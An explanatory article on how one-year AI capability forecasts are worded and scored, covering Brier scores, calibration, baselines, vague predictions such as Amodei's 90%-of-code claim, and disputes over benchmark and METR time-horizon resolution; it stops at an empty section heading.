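# Forecasting AI capability milestones one year ahead: the track record of enthusiasts and experts

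## What a one-year AI forecast is and how it is scored

An AI capability forecast states what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by some date. For most of the field's history, these forecasts were about machines as capable as people, and the dates were decades away. In the 2020s, it became common for researchers, company leaders, hobbyists and professional forecasters to predict what AI will do within about a year. These predictions can be checked when the year ends.

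How well anyone can check a forecast depends on its wording. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, made a numerical forecast for the same year. She used the "50% time horizon", a measure of how long a task AI can complete, which the evaluation nonprofit METR publishes. Her median forecast for the longest time horizon METR would have reported by 31 December 2026 was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance to less than 15 hours and a 20% chance to more than roughly 40 hours.

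Altman may well have been right, but "likely" could mean 55% or 95%, and people can argue for years over which insights are novel. If Cotra's statement turns out to be wrong, everyone will be able to tell. Within weeks, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she thought it was failing. A forecast in the strict sense is a statement like hers, which gives a date along with a probability, a number or a range. Resolution means deciding what the outcome was, under rules fixed in advance.

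### Who makes these forecasts

Enthusiasts are people who follow AI closely and like to make numerical forecasts about it. The newsletter AI Digest surveyed 421 of them about 2025, recruiting mostly through its readers and the social network X. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

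AI researchers count as domain experts because they work in the field, whatever their forecasting record. Superforecasters are generalists who proved accurate in earlier tournaments on questions about elections, wars or prices, and they may know little about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes LEAP, a standing panel that polls both groups every month, along with industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Company leaders see models before the public does, and they also have products to sell. Crowd platforms such as Metaculus let anyone post a probability and revise it until the question closes. In prediction markets, participants bet money on the outcome, and the price serves as the probability.

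A crowd forecast combines many people's forecasts into one. The enthusiasts' survey takes each person's median and then the median of those, a simple method that the AI Futures Project describes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. One absurd answer barely changes the result. However, the result doesn't show how much respondents disagreed, so a reader who sees 60% can't tell whether the answers ran from 55% to 65% or from 30% to 90%.

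### What counts as a capability milestone

The most common milestone is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming problems from real software projects, and forecasters predict what share of them the best system will solve by the end of the year. Such questions are easy to settle as long as somebody publishes the score. But benchmarks can saturate, meaning that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. This can happen well below 100%. Epoch AI cites analyses estimating that 5 to 10% of SWE-bench Verified's problems contain errors, so a forecast of 97% is partly a bet that systems will match incorrect answers in the benchmark. The problem is now general, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that "benchmarks are saturating".

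Other milestones describe a task in words. In a 2016 survey, machine learning researchers predicted when AI would fold laundry as well as humans, write good Python code and win the World Series of Poker. A layperson can understand these milestones, but someone has to judge whether a demonstration counts. Their forecasts were for when each task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) later checked the forecasts but could only see what labs had done publicly, and he warned that his count of feasible tasks was therefore probably too low.

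Time horizons are meant to avoid both problems by measuring AI in terms of how long tasks take humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

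People often misread time horizons. The horizon is measured by how long the tasks take humans, not by how long an AI can work unattended, and agents usually finish several times faster than the humans did. A two-hour horizon means about a 50% success rate across two-hour tasks, but the chance of success can differ greatly from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, so they resemble what a new contractor would need, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) put the horizon of the top models of November 2026 at about a human working week.

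METR called its enlarged task set "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra was therefore forecasting a value, 24 hours, that METR could not yet measure, and she noted that METR would need new tasks to do so. The new tasks arrived on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes them as much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

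Surveys of AI capability forecasts often include forecasts of revenue or public opinion, which depend on more than capability. Cotra also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $110 billion in December 2026. That figure depends on prices, competitors and how fast customers sign up, as well as on what the models can do. The share of Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem is even less closely tied to capability. A person can be good at forecasting capability and poor at forecasting these other outcomes, or the reverse. The 2025 enthusiasts were good at only one of the two, so a single grade for "AI predictions" would mix two skills.

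### The Brier score

The standard way to grade a probability comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "playing the system", shading their forecasts to suit whatever scoring rule was in force. He wanted a rule under which the honest number is also the best one. For yes-or-no events the version in common use is:

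Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

Suppose an AI system reaches a milestone before the deadline. A forecaster who gave it a 10% chance gets a penalty of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 60% gets (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the system had missed the milestone, the penalties would have been 0.01 and 0.36. The first forecaster risked a large penalty for the chance of a small one, which is sensible when the event is improbable. When penalties are averaged over many questions, 0 is perfect and 1 means always certain and always wrong. Always saying 50% gives 0.25, and picking probabilities at random gives about 0.33.

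Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. If someone believes the probability is p but reports f, the expected penalty is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The choice of f doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when f equals p. A pundit who believes 70% but announces 95% to sound bold should expect an extra penalty of 0.0625 each time.

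Published Brier scores may be on either of two scales. Brier's original formula adds the error for "rain" to the error for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the modern figure, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* demonstrates. Some forecasters instead use a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The 60% forecast above would score 0.51, and the 10% forecast would score 2.30. The score is infinite if the forecaster gave a 0% probability to what happened.

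### Calibrated and still uninformative

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent forecasts at 70% has about a 15% chance of seeing five or fewer come true, so a short list of AI predictions is not enough to tell whether someone is well calibrated.

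A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Brier gave an example of ten forecasts in which it rained three times. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. That person scores 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. The actual forecaster in the example, who varied the probability from one occasion to the next, did better, scoring about 0.095. The AI equivalent of the first forecaster is a person who knows that roughly a third of the milestones on lists like this one come true each year and writes 33% beside every item.

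That 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7, so it reflects how often it rained and not any skill. On a set of long shots where one event in ten happens, always forecasting 10% scores 0.09, which looks far better but shows no more skill. The US weather agency NOAA therefore warns in its training slides against comparing Brier scores from different samples. Its solution is the Brier skill score, which divides the forecaster's score by that of a reference forecast and subtracts the result from 1. Brier's forecaster gets about 0.55 against the constant 30% forecast. Zero means no improvement on the reference, and a negative number means the forecaster did worse than the reference.

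### Scoring numbers and ranges

The answer to many AI questions is a quantity, so the forecaster gives a range. Interval coverage is the share of these ranges that contain the true value. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours runs from her 20th to her 80th percentile, so it is a 60% interval. If she gave ten such intervals, about six should contain the outcome. Only two would suggest overconfidence, while all ten would suggest that her ranges were wider than necessary. Scoring also has to account for the width of the ranges, because a forecaster could get perfect coverage by answering "between 0 and 100%" to every benchmark question.

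Percentile placement keeps more information by recording where the outcome fell in the forecaster's own distribution. If the longest reported horizon at the end of 2026 is 15 hours, it lands at Cotra's 20th percentile; at 24 hours, it lands at her 50th. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's outcomes spread evenly across the percentiles. If they cluster near the top, the forecaster keeps guessing too low, and if they cluster at both ends, the forecaster's ranges are too narrow.

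AI forecasts are harder to evaluate because one strong model tends to raise every benchmark score at once. Epoch AI found that results on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey were correlated. Five outcomes above a forecaster's median in one year may therefore reflect a single surprise.

### Baselines, and why a hit rate needs one

In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts the episode and gives figures showing that Finley correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, all of which the constant "no tornado" forecast would have missed. The percentage of correct forecasts can therefore make a useless method look better than a useful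 one.

Many track records in AI forecasting are hit rates, the share of predictions that came true. The yearly *State of AI Report*, for example, grades its own predictions as hit, partial or miss, without probabilities. A hit rate doesn't show whether the predictions were bold. A forecaster could score well in most years by predicting that AI will achieve none of twenty spectacular feats by the next December.

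A baseline is a simple rule that a forecaster should beat. The simplest is "no change", which predicts that next year's value will equal today's. It is harder to beat than it sounds. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, cites a finding that half of the forecasts across several businesses did no better. In AI, "no change" is usually easier to beat because scores rise, but how much easier depends heavily on the starting score. The enthusiasts' median forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, and the outcome was 80.9%, a miss of about 7 points. The best score when the survey opened was 55%, so "no change" missed by about 26 points. Weeks later OpenAI announced o3, which scored 71.7%, and "no change" from that score missed by about 9 points, only 2 more than the enthusiasts.

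The tougher baseline assumes that the trend continues, which requires choosing a trend. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave doubling times for the 50% time horizon on its original task set and on a revised one. The table projects the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model at the time, one year ahead at each rate.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time, original tasks | 4 h 49 min grows in a year to | Doubling time, revised tasks | 5 h 20 min grows in a year to |
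|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours | 197 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 22 hours | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 49 hours | 89 days | 93 hours |

Cotra made her forecast of 24 hours about two weeks before the revision. It was close to the 22 hours that the original tasks and the trend since 2023 would have given. Compared with that row, her forecast added little to extrapolating the trend, but compared with the bottom right corner of the table, it was far too cautious. Choosing the baseline afterwards can make any forecaster look too cautious or too bold, so a fair comparison fixes the baseline beforehand and uses only data that the forecaster could have had.

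A steady trend can also change. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, read the revised data as showing tenfold growth a year but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once one newer training method took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Forecasters who extend the trend line also assume that equal multiples of the time horizon are equally hard to achieve, which is not always true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

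### Why one year

A one-year forecast can be scored soon enough to hold the forecasters accountable and let them use the result to correct their next forecast. Levermore had to wait more than six years to grade part of the 2016 survey, and many of the forecast dates were still in the future.

A year is also long enough to make forecasting difficult. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR added five successive versions from one company to its chart: GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Someone who forecasts a year ahead is describing systems several generations on that nobody has built yet, so having tried the current one is not enough.

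The exact day of a forecast matters because benchmark scores can change a lot within a month. The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% in mid-December 2024 to 24% when OpenAI announced o3 later that month. The AI Futures Project ranks the 138 people who answered the 2025 survey before the announcement separately from the 275 who answered after it.

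## Predictions worded so that they cannot be scored

Every score described so far needs a probability and an outcome. Much of what people say in public about AI's next year supplies neither.

The simplest reason a prediction cannot be scored is that it has no deadline. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy think tank. He said he expected AI to take over "eventually" the parts of programming that still need a human (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). However long that takes to happen, the prediction can never be marked wrong.

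Other predictions have no threshold. Amodei also spoke of AI writing "essentially all of the code", which might mean 95% or 99.9%. When a prediction like this partly comes true, graders tend to give it half credit. The State of AI Report describes its predictions as falsifiable, but its scorecard marks 13 of the 69 graded ones as "partial". Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partials get half credit.

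Many forecasters write "could", "may" or "may well" instead of giving a probability. Amodei, for example, said that AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code. He can claim to have foreseen this if it happens, but the prediction can't be marked wrong if it doesn't.

Some predictions can't be scored because a key term is too vague. One of the *State of AI Report*'s forecasts for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person, and the field has no agreed test for it. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), Elon Musk said in October 2025 that Grok 5, a model his company xAI was planning, had a 10% chance of being AGI. Even with that probability, nobody can compute a Brier score for the forecast without first settling what AGI is.

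A prediction can also describe a clear event without saying what evidence would show whether it happened. The *State of AI Report* expects an AI-led cyberattack to steal the complete weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of a leading lab's closed model. A lab whose weights were stolen might not notice, or might not disclose the theft. If no theft is reported by the end of 2027, the forecaster can still say that one happened in secret.

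Finally, some forecasters don't specify the population their prediction covers. Amodei's best-known forecast was that AI would soon be writing 90% of "the code", and people have argued ever since about whose code he meant.

Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, an online tracker, labels statements that are too vague to evaluate "unfalsifiable" and doesn't score them. It's hard to see what else a tracker could do, but the practice benefits vague forecasters. Someone who makes only vague predictions never records a miss, while someone like Cotra, who publishes percentiles, regularly does.

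### How people read "likely"

Missing probabilities are the best-studied of these gaps, largely because of an incident at the CIA. In March 1951 its Office of National Estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

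Kent proposed a table that assigned odds to words. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" would mean 75%, give or take 12, and so on down to "almost certainly not" at 7%. He reserved "possible", "may", "might" and "could" for events to which an analyst could not attach odds. He objected to "may well", which he called a way to "fudge", because it implies odds that the writer won't state. He also hoped that "we think" would come to mean the same as "probable". By these definitions, a chief executive who says "I think we'll be there" is giving odds of about 75%, but one who says "we may be" isn't giving any odds.

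Kent gave up trying to get his colleagues to adopt the table. Other organizations have since drawn up their own, and the tables differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the UN's climate panel and 60–90% for NATO.

Experiments have mostly supported Kent. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports from earlier studies that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that people, as a group, still give higher numbers to more confident phrases. Researchers showed 94 people statements combined with 14 different phrases of uncertainty and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. Nobody could check the statements, so the participants' own knowledge couldn't affect their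 answers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five expressions whose readings overlap enough to support a standard scale. "Likely" and "unlikely" are plausible choices, but the list also includes "possible", which is hard to reconcile with a range of 17% to 89%.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites a 1986 finding that people also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common. If that carries over to AI, a reader who expects fast progress will take Altman's "likely" to mean a higher probability than a skeptic will, and the two will disagree afterwards about how wrong he was.

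The largest gaps come from medicine. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of laypeople. The average reading of "common" ranged from 34% in one study to 71% in another. "Rare" averaged about 10%, at least 100 times the frequency set by European guidelines for drug labels, which reserve the word for side effects that affect between 0.01% and 0.1% of patients.

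Publishing a table of definitions doesn't fix this, because people don't look at it. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each writer meant. They then measured the overlap between each person's range and the official one, as a share of the total span of both. Someone who answered 1–15% when the official range was 5–20% would score 53%. The average was 32% when people saw only the words. Adding a link to the table or a pop-up made little difference, but printing the official range in brackets after the phrase raised the average to 66%. Forecasters can still use a word like "likely" if they write a number after it, such as "(70%)".

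### How much accuracy rounding costs

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested the objection that numerical probabilities are mostly false precision. It used 888,328 forecasts from 1,832 people, who answered 380 questions about world politics in a US government-funded tournament between 2011 and 2015.

The researchers made good forecasts vaguer and measured the effect on accuracy. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin and recalculated the Brier score. Two bins represent phrases like "we believe", from which a reader can tell only which side of 50% the analyst is on, so every forecast above 50% becomes 75%. Three bins represent low, moderate and high confidence. Seven represent a vocabulary like the ones intelligence agencies recommend. The table gives the average increase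 in the Brier score. A higher score means less accurate forecasts.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The bottom row looks more dramatic than it is because superforecasters were often nearly certain and right, so their penalties were small enough for rounding to multiply many times over. A forecast of 98% for an event that happens receives a penalty of 0.0004. Rounding it to 75% raises the penalty to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. On the median question, rounding to two bins raised the superforecasters' score by 142%, which is still a heavy loss of accuracy.

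For everyone else, replacing "I think so" with a seven-step scale recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, and replacing the scale with exact percentages adds little. Someone predicting what AI will do next year needs to state roughly how likely it is, but doesn't need to decide between 62% and 65%.

This finding carries over only partly to year-ahead forecasts, because people made the tournament forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Also, nobody in the tournament forecast in words. The rounding assumes that every reader takes a phrase at exactly its midpoint, which Kent's colleagues certainly didn't, so the real loss from using words is probably larger than the table suggests.

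### Was AI writing 90% of the code?

Amodei's forecast left much unspecified even though it had a date and a number. Asked about jobs, he said that AI was progressing fastest in programming and that a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was not far off. "I think we'll be there in three to six months", he said, and within twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and make the design decisions.

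The deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the threshold was 90%. He didn't say whose code he meant, what counted as "writing" it, or who would measure the percentage.

If Amodei meant all the code in the world, he was wrong. When the six months were up, *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said That in Six Months...* judged the forecast "Not even close." The article also misreported him, moving "essentially all" from twelve months to three. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the true share would have to be more than double Claude's estimate for the forecast to be right. In March 2026, AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All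 Code in 12 Months* judged that the twelve-month claim had held up "not well", citing figures for AI-written code of about 25% at Google in late 2024 and 30% at Microsoft by mid-2025. Both figures were well out of date by then.

The words "what we are finding" suggest that Amodei may have meant only Anthropic. The AI safety group Redwood Research adopted that reading, which it called charitable, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, and concluded that as of October 2025 the answer was still no. But at about the same time, in reply to people who thought he had been wrong, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was now "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. If he had only ever meant Anthropic, he would have had no reason to mention the other companies.

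Later figures help, although they measure different things. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote 100% of his code and that he hadn't written any himself for more than two months. But someone who runs an AI coding tool is not a typical programmer. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* reports that, across the company, Claude wrote more than 80% of the production code merged in May 2026. Anthropic would presumably have said so if the share had passed 90%. If it was still below 90% fourteen months after the forecast, it probably hadn't reached 90% after six months.

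Amodei's forecast was false for code worldwide and probably false for Anthropic's production code. It may have been true, perhaps a little late, for all code produced at Anthropic, including experiments and scripts that people run once and delete. AI makes such code very easy to produce, and Redwood Research pointed out that this raises AI's share of the code without adding much value.

### The same forecast as a question

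Here is a version that somebody could have resolved:

> Will AI have written at least 90% of the lines of code that Anthropic adds to its main production codebase in September 2025? A line counts as AI-written if a model generated it and no person rewrote it before the merge. Files that ordinary software generates automatically do not count. An outside auditor will publish the share by 31 December 2025. If none does, the question is void.

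September is the end of the six-month window. The question requires an auditor because the forecaster's own company would otherwise supply the evidence. Voiding the question when no audited figure appears protects a forecaster whose claim nobody measured, but it also lets a company escape a bad result by refusing the audit. A stricter version would resolve to "no" instead.

Amodei would then have had to give a probability. If he had chosen 75%, Kent's value for "probable", and the answer was no, his penalty would have been 0.75², or about 0.56, compared with 0.25 for saying 50%.

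The claim about the whole world needs a separate question that names a sample of software projects and a published method for recognizing AI-written code. That claim deserves a much lower probability. The twelve-month claim also needs its own question, with a figure such as 99% in place of "essentially all" and a probability in place of "may". People can still disagree about how to resolve questions this specific, but they would have one sentence to interpret instead of five.

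### Excuses after a miss

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events for almost twenty years and recorded what they said when they were wrong. Two summaries of his 2005 book, Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* and one by CXO Advisory, list the usual defenses. Experts said that the event almost happened, that only the timing was off, that they had bad luck, that they had made "the right mistake" because it is better to be safe than sorry, or that the questions covered too short a period to reveal the real trend.

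Forecasters can fairly claim to have been "almost right" if they accept the same defense from others. Tetlock's experts wanted credit for their own near misses but almost never gave it to others who had predicted something that nearly happened. Numerical forecasts avoid this problem because the score already accounts for the size of the miss. The enthusiasts who expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified don't need to argue that they were close, because the actual result was 80.9% and they can be scored on the 7.1-point difference.

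The defense that "only the timing was off" is weaker in this field than in most, because a one-year forecast is usually about timing. Everyone agrees that AI will write more code at some point. The length of the delay is still informative. If AI had been writing 90% of Anthropic's production code after twelve months instead of six, Amodei would have been wrong about the speed by a factor of two, but much closer than a critic who said it would take a decade. Forecasters use this defense honestly when they accept the miss and report the delay, but if they keep moving the date, they are predicting only that the milestone will be reached eventually, which cannot be scored.

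Forecasters can reasonably blame a wrong prediction on bad luck only if they gave a probability and the rest of their record doesn't suggest overconfidence.

The "right mistake" defense doesn't justify inflating a probability, even when it justifies a warning. If a 10% chance of disaster is enough reason to prepare, the forecaster can say 10% and explain why that is enough. When Tetlock adjusted his scores to allow for this defense, the worst-performing group, the "hedgehogs" who applied one big idea to everything, still trailed. Hedgehogs were also the ones who said they would be proved right in the long run, but they held opposing ideologies, so only a few of them could be.

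Many experts remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, so they needed no excuse for their forecasts. The only remedy is to write the forecast down.

### What loose wording is good for

Kent called his opponents "poets", but he reported their case fairly. They said the evidence often can't support particular odds, and that many readers take away only a general impression, however carefully the writer chooses the words. Kent admitted the second point and said he deplored it. US intelligence officials were still making a version of the first argument in 2007, when they explained that exact numbers would "imply more rigor than we intend".

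Later research has weakened both arguments. Rounding the numbers in Friedman's tournament made the forecasts less accurate, so their precision was not false. And in 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people wanted numbers, either alone or alongside words. These people were mainly patients, and readers of AI forecasts may differ, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to like numbers less.

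The better argument for loose wording is that a question precise enough to score may not be the one that matters. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay on LessWrong, observes that forecasting practice improves people's calibration on questions they already track but does very little to help them decide which questions to ask. Amodei, for example, was talking about jobs when he made the code forecast, and the carefully worded question above would tell us almost nothing about them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, he later said that if Claude writes 90% of the code, a company usually needs just as many engineers and might need more. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI writes that much of the code.

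The share of code written by AI reveals little about how much code people write, as Anthropic's own figures illustrate. AI Productivity's *Anthropic* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, with AI writing over 80% of what they merged. One fifth of eight is 1.6, so people there could have been writing more code by hand than before, even though their share had fallen below a fifth.

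Scenarios can cover what such questions miss. In the same talk, Amodei described "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": AI systems as able as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, which could do any remote job and work on tasks lasting weeks or months. He thought it might take two to four years. A listener can use that picture to think about medicine, employment or national security, which is harder to do with a forecast of a benchmark score. He put his confidence at 70 or 80%, but the picture has so many parts that nobody could say which must come true for him to have been right.

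Adding detail to a story makes it seem more likely, even though it becomes less likely. Tetlock once asked experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 100%, as they should. When he split the same question into detailed scenarios, with election results, referendums and recessions, the probabilities added up to 158% on average. Among the flexible, eclectic thinkers who were otherwise his best forecasters, the total was 209%. Each scenario seemed plausible on its own, but a scenario with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has only about a 33% chance of happening in full.

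## Precise questions whose outcome was still disputed

Even a question as specific as the rewritten version of Amodei's forecast can have a disputed outcome, because whoever writes it has to guess, a year ahead, which tests will still exist, who will run them and what shortcuts people will find.

### The test changed during the year

OSWorld measures how well AI can operate a computer, using 361 simple tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. When the 2025 enthusiasts' survey opened, the best system completed 24.5% of them, and the median forecast for the end of the year was 60%. During 2025 the benchmark's makers rewrote many of the tasks to remove errors and released the result as OSWorld-Verified, so the year-end scores came from a different set of tasks than the score forecasters had started from. Part of the rise may have had nothing to do with better AI, because correcting a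 faulty task can make an impossible problem solvable. Epoch AI also revised the final figure from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

The same survey asked about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The ability to persuade people was one of four areas covered by the company's 2023 safety framework. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that the persuasion rating would rise from medium to high in 2025. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, and the organizers voided the question. They could have resolved it to "no", since OpenAI never raised the rating. That would have rewarded respondents who doubted that a company would publish a worse rating for its own product, but it would also have treated the end of the ratings as evidence that the risk had stayed the same.

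Cotra's time horizon forecast soon ran into a similar problem. On 29 January 2026, two weeks after she made it, METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. METR considers the new set an improvement but thinks it probably measures a slightly different quantity. In March, METR (2026) explained that it had fixed a statistical mistake, which cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Cotra had forecast a time horizon in hours, and METR's method of estimating it had changed twice in seven weeks.

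### The rules left something out

The MATH benchmark consists of problems from mathematics competitions. Metaculus ran questions on the best score any AI system would reach on it by the end of June in successive years. By the 2023 deadline, the best score that counted was 69.6%. Soon afterwards, a paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code while it worked. A reader asked whether this result would count, since nothing in the question's text ruled it out.

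One of the people behind the benchmark replied that code shouldn't count. Competitors take these exams without calculators, as did the people whose scores serve as the human comparison. Many of the problems are also far easier with a computer, because a short program can try a thousand possible answers until one fits, and the test then measures whether the AI can write that program. These are good reasons for a ban, but the ban appeared in a comment under a related question from early 2022, and he conceded that the newer question might not include it. A forecaster who read only the question could fairly have expected code to count. The paper came too late to affect the 2023 result, but the question for June 2024 was still open, and the two readings were almost 15 points apart.

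The rules did settle the cases they covered. One method would have added about 10 points to the 2023 score, but it didn't count because it had used training data that the rules prohibited, and nobody seems to have objected.

Forecasters can also interpret a question differently even when its rules are complete. The enthusiasts' survey included a question on the "annualized" revenue of three AI companies, meaning the current rate projected over a full year. When revenue is growing fast, that figure is much higher than what the companies took in during the year. Epoch AI read respondents' 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to the annualized figure and two to the full-year total, while 22 were too vague to classify. Epoch AI doubts that misreading explains much of the error on this question, but with so many unclear explanations, it can't rule out that a sizable minority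 forecast something else.

### The score depended on who ran the test

The FrontierMath score of 24% for o3 was OpenAI's own figure, announced in December 2024. When the company released o3 the following April, Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, measured about 10%. Both results could be correct, because the released model was not identical to the announced one, and OpenAI may also have used more computing power per problem, better tools or a different selection of problems. But a question about "the best score by the end of the year" needs to specify whose results count. The survey used OpenAI's figure as its updated starting point. If it had accepted only independent results, forecasters would have started from a much lower number.

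An outcome can also depend on which models are tested. RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts. Its official result for 2025 was 1.13, achieved by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, but nobody had published scores for them. The Gemini result also covered only five of the seven problems. The maximum score varies by problem from 1.25 to 2.53, and the seven maximums average 1.82. With two problems missing, that average could be from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two. The forecast was for all seven problems, so it is not quite comparable with the result, though the two numbers nearly matched.

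Even one organization's results can vary with the software it uses. When METR moved its tests to new software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes on the old system to 164 on the new one, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on the old system, which METR takes as evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the prompts and tools around them. A question about whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would exceed 150 minutes would have resolved "no" under the old system and "yes" under the new one.

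### The measure ran out

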